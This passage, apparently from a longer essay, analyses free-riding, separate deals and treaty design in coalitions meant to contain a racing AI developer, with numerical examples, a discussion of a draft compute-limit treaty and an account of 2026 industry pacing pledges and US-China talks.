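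Cautious members may each wait for another to act. Suppose any one member can do the whole job for 600 units, anything a second member spends is wasted, and the members can't agree on who should act. In the equilibrium where each member acts with the same probability, the chance that nobody acts is about 6% with two members, 14% with four and 20% with ten.

Differences in size produce Olson and Zeckhauser's second result. Suppose four linear members hold 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 units. Removing the 20% danger is worth about 800 units to the largest and at most 400 to any other. If containment cost 600 units, only the largest would pay for it alone, losing 15% of its holdings while the others paid nothing. If it cost 1,000 units, no member would pay for it alone, although it would be worth about 1,600 to the four together.

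The historical record is less clear than the theory. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that states weren't tempted to free-ride as a first resort during the Cold War. He thinks that if European allies appear to free-ride now, it is because they agreed with the United States not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members of an AI coalition could likewise contribute by giving up their own frontier projects, which wouldn't show up in a comparison of their spending on containment.

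Allies can also make the opposite mistake. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) distinguish "buck-passing", where each state leaves a threat to the others, from "chain-ganging", where states let a reckless ally pull them into its war. They argue that states pass the buck when defence seems to have the advantage, because they can wait while others fight, and chain-gang when attack does, because they can't risk losing an ally.

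While the holdout looked far behind, each member of an AI coalition would have reason to let others pay for inspectors and export controls. Once the holdout seemed close to a decisive system, the most frightened member might attack its data centres, which could draw the rest into a war they hadn't chosen.

### Separate deals with the holdout

A member might instead make a separate deal with the holdout. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) notes that scholars have traditionally expected states to unite against a growing power, while practitioners have often expected them to join it. As its title suggests, a state may join for gain as well as out of fear.

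Suppose the holdout offers to leave any member alone if that member pays it and stops helping the others. The next table uses the contest formula with m = 2 and assumes that each remaining member is left with 1 unit if the holdout wins. For simplicity, it also assumes that the payments don't make the holdout stronger.

| Members that have already left | Holdout's chance of winning | Most a logarithmic member would pay to leave | Most a linear member would pay to leave |
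|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 721 | 118 |
| One | 10% | 1,065 | 200 |
| Two | 20% | 1,563 | 400 |
| Three | 50% | 1,955 | 1,000 |

Each departure increases the danger to those who stay, so the holdout can demand more from the next member. A member that expects the coalition to break up should therefore try to leave first. If all four members had logarithmic utility and gave up the most they were willing to, the holdout would end up with about 7,300 of the 10,000 units without fighting anyone. Members with linear utility would give it much less, so this tactic works better against a coalition of cautious members.

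A member that thinks ahead has good reason to refuse such a deal. Once the coalition is gone, nobody can make the holdout keep its promises, and the payments will have made it richer. A holdout known to want total control would struggle to persuade members to accept one. The tactic is most dangerous when the holdout seems to have limited aims and the members already doubt one another.

### Rules that give members a reason to stay

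Environmental treaties have a similar problem, because a country can enjoy a cleaner atmosphere without contributing and no world government can make it join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that have to work without outside enforcement and finds that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) shows that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

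To see why, suppose the four equal members are linear and signatories share the 600-unit cost equally. Two signatories would pay 300 each and keep 1,700, which is better than the 1,600 they would have without a treaty. If a third signed, each would keep 1,800, but any of the three could then leave and keep 2,000, because the other two would carry on. So two members sign and the other two free-ride. If all four are logarithmic, and so fear the danger more, the coalition shrinks to one member, because that member would pay the whole cost rather than face the danger.

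One remedy is to let the treaty take effect only when enough members have ratified it. If all four must ratify, none can free-ride. Each member then chooses between a working treaty, which leaves it with 1,850 units after it gives up 150, and no treaty, which leaves it with 1,600.

The rule depends on the members' willingness to enforce it even when doing so hurts them. If three have ratified and the fourth refuses, the three would rather go ahead and keep 1,800 each than abandon the treaty. The fourth may refuse because it expects this. The rule also gives every required member a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and some of them never have. Founders of an AI settlement should therefore require ratification only from the members they need for containment, and not from the contender they expect to refuse.

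Another remedy is to penalise outsiders. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) found that without sanctions on non-participants, the only stable climate coalitions were ones whose members hardly cut emissions, but that small trade penalties could produce a large, stable coalition with deep cuts. According to Peterson's *Climate Club*, an entry in a climate policy contest, Nordhaus's modelling implied that a 4% duty on imports from outsiders could attract high participation with a carbon price of up to $50 a ton. Deeper cuts would need better technology.

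In the four-member example, a penalty of slightly more than 150 units, or 7.5% of a member's holdings, would make free-riding worse than signing. But it would hardly deter a racer. The linear holdout with a secret head start in the last section expected 5,000 units from racing and 2,000 from keeping its share, so it would accept the penalty to stay outside. Climate clubs can also tolerate some failure, since one more polluter makes the atmosphere only slightly worse, while one successful racer could end the settlement.

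Members can also withhold some benefits from a holdout, such as technology, though not protection from a global catastrophe. If the holdout needed the technology to race, withholding it would do more than a tariff, because it would lower the holdout's chance of winning as well as its income.

### What AI proposals offer to outsiders

Computer chips fit that description, and several proposals use them as the reward for joining. Under Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Signatories would restrict outsiders' access to high-end hardware and could get technical help managing their own AI systems.

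*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more detailed. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Some recent models exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The halt could last for decades. The treaty would postpone the technology, whereas a settlement to share abundance would divide the proceeds, but both face the same problem with outsiders.

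Under the draft, only members could own or operate the chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. The treaty's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Members could still rent chips in monitored data centres to outsiders, although Scher and colleagues suggest banning that too if necessary. Members would need special permission to sell chip-making equipment even to one another, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

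Under the draft, if an outsider or a member pursued superintelligence anyway, any member could take "Protective Actions" such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would also have to explain the action publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and they couldn't annex territory. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and an Executive Council would review each action.

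These terms deal with free-riding better than a promise to slow down would, because a state that wanted chips for hospitals or factories would lose them by staying out. Scher and colleagues also expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. They think global coverage is essential. In their view, an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

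The terms are weaker against a determined racer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips, and they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the limit today would fit within it after about two years. The draft restricts research for this reason, but outsiders wouldn't have agreed to the restriction.

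The problem is harder if one of the two great powers is the racer. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and a member wouldn't need the Council's approval for a Protective Action. But against a nuclear power, such an action could be the ruinous war from the earlier example. Because members could act alone, a single frightened member could also drag the others into a fight, a problem known as chain-ganging.

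Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, it would impose costs on industry, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could misuse its controls over chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist and propose building up to it in stages.

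Middle powers could try to begin without the two largest powers. Their best asset is their place in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. If the states that host such companies refused to supply racers, they could have far more influence than their wealth suggests. They would need that influence, because in the contest formula with m = 2, a racer with 40% of the world's resources has an 80% chance of beating a coalition with 20%.

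But a middle power that depends on Washington for its defence would find it hard to cut off American companies, and a great power could offer any middle power a profitable separate deal. *The Closing Window* points out that a more divided world would leave more actors to satisfy, and that the two great powers could no longer count on their allies to follow them. Scher and colleagues would allow states with particular leverage over AI to join the Executive Council, which might persuade them to cooperate, but each new member would also get a veto.

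### The pledges of 2026

Events in 2026 gave an early look at how contenders behave when nearly everyone praises restraint. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

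Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes his three steps. The first is the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic committed to host. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards, possibly with limited exemptions from antitrust law. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement, particularly with China, that allowed for the risk of secret cheating.

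Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described this as the four biggest laboratories endorsing a slower pace. Meta wasn't one of them. In November, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published his own warning about losing control of superintelligence.

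The US government didn't join them. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. On 29 September he instead signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors and independent board committees. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

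Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it did produce the dialogue mentioned earlier and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After a second meeting that month, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this.

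On 30 November several companies asked for stronger action. Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and wanted companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, summarises these proposals.

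By early December, the results were modest.

| Pledge or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower development | Anthropic had pushed back releases and delayed one round of initial training by six weeks |
| Legal limits on development | No new laws since Amodei's September essay |
| Internal teams and outside auditors under the accord | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum internal standards and a first board review under the accord | Due by 31 January 2027 |
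| US-China talks and incident channel | Talks launched and the channel in preparation |

The accord's dates come from a statement the White House made after a meeting with the companies on 3 December, as reported in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to the first deadline but would only "aim" to hold the board reviews by the second.

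This looks like the free-riding that Olson and Zeckhauser predicted, but it is weak evidence for their theory. Eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law, and the accord's first deadlines hadn't arrived. A company may also delay a model for its own reasons, so Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't show how much it would give up for a common agreement. Still, the accord's reported terms wouldn't have changed the incentives much, because they included no minimum membership, no penalties for outsiders and no benefits reserved for members.

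Amodei wrote in November that only law could guarantee universal compliance. That is reasonable for American companies, because their government could penalise any that refused. Law doesn't help between the United States and China, because no government has authority over both. It isn't a neutral solution at home either. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but companies making many small custom models could not. Supporters of the rules reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

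### Why a refusal proves little about preferences

A contender could reject these proposals without being risk-neutral or expansionist. Trump's fear of losing ground to China is a reason to race defensively, and a cautious contender could share it. He also said at a summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and considered AI "almost completely good", so he may simply dislike international rules and think the danger is small. Sacks objected to who would bear the costs.

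Companies have further reasons to refuse. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Antitrust law may stop rivals from agreeing to slow down even when they want to. Others may be holding back in the hope that someone else will contribute, and in the four-member example both logarithmic and linear contenders faced that temptation.

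Joining an accord is also poor evidence that a signatory is cautious. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. A company that expects to win might sign an accord that lacks enforcement because it gives up little by signing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic continues to race towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of good conduct, and so encourages others to race.

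A refusal would be stronger evidence that a contender wants the gamble itself if the offer removed the other reasons to refuse. A free-rider should join once staying out is worse for it than joining, and a frightened contender should be more willing to join if it can see that its rivals have stopped. Exemptions for small developers would address part of Sacks's objection. By December 2026, nobody had made such an offer.
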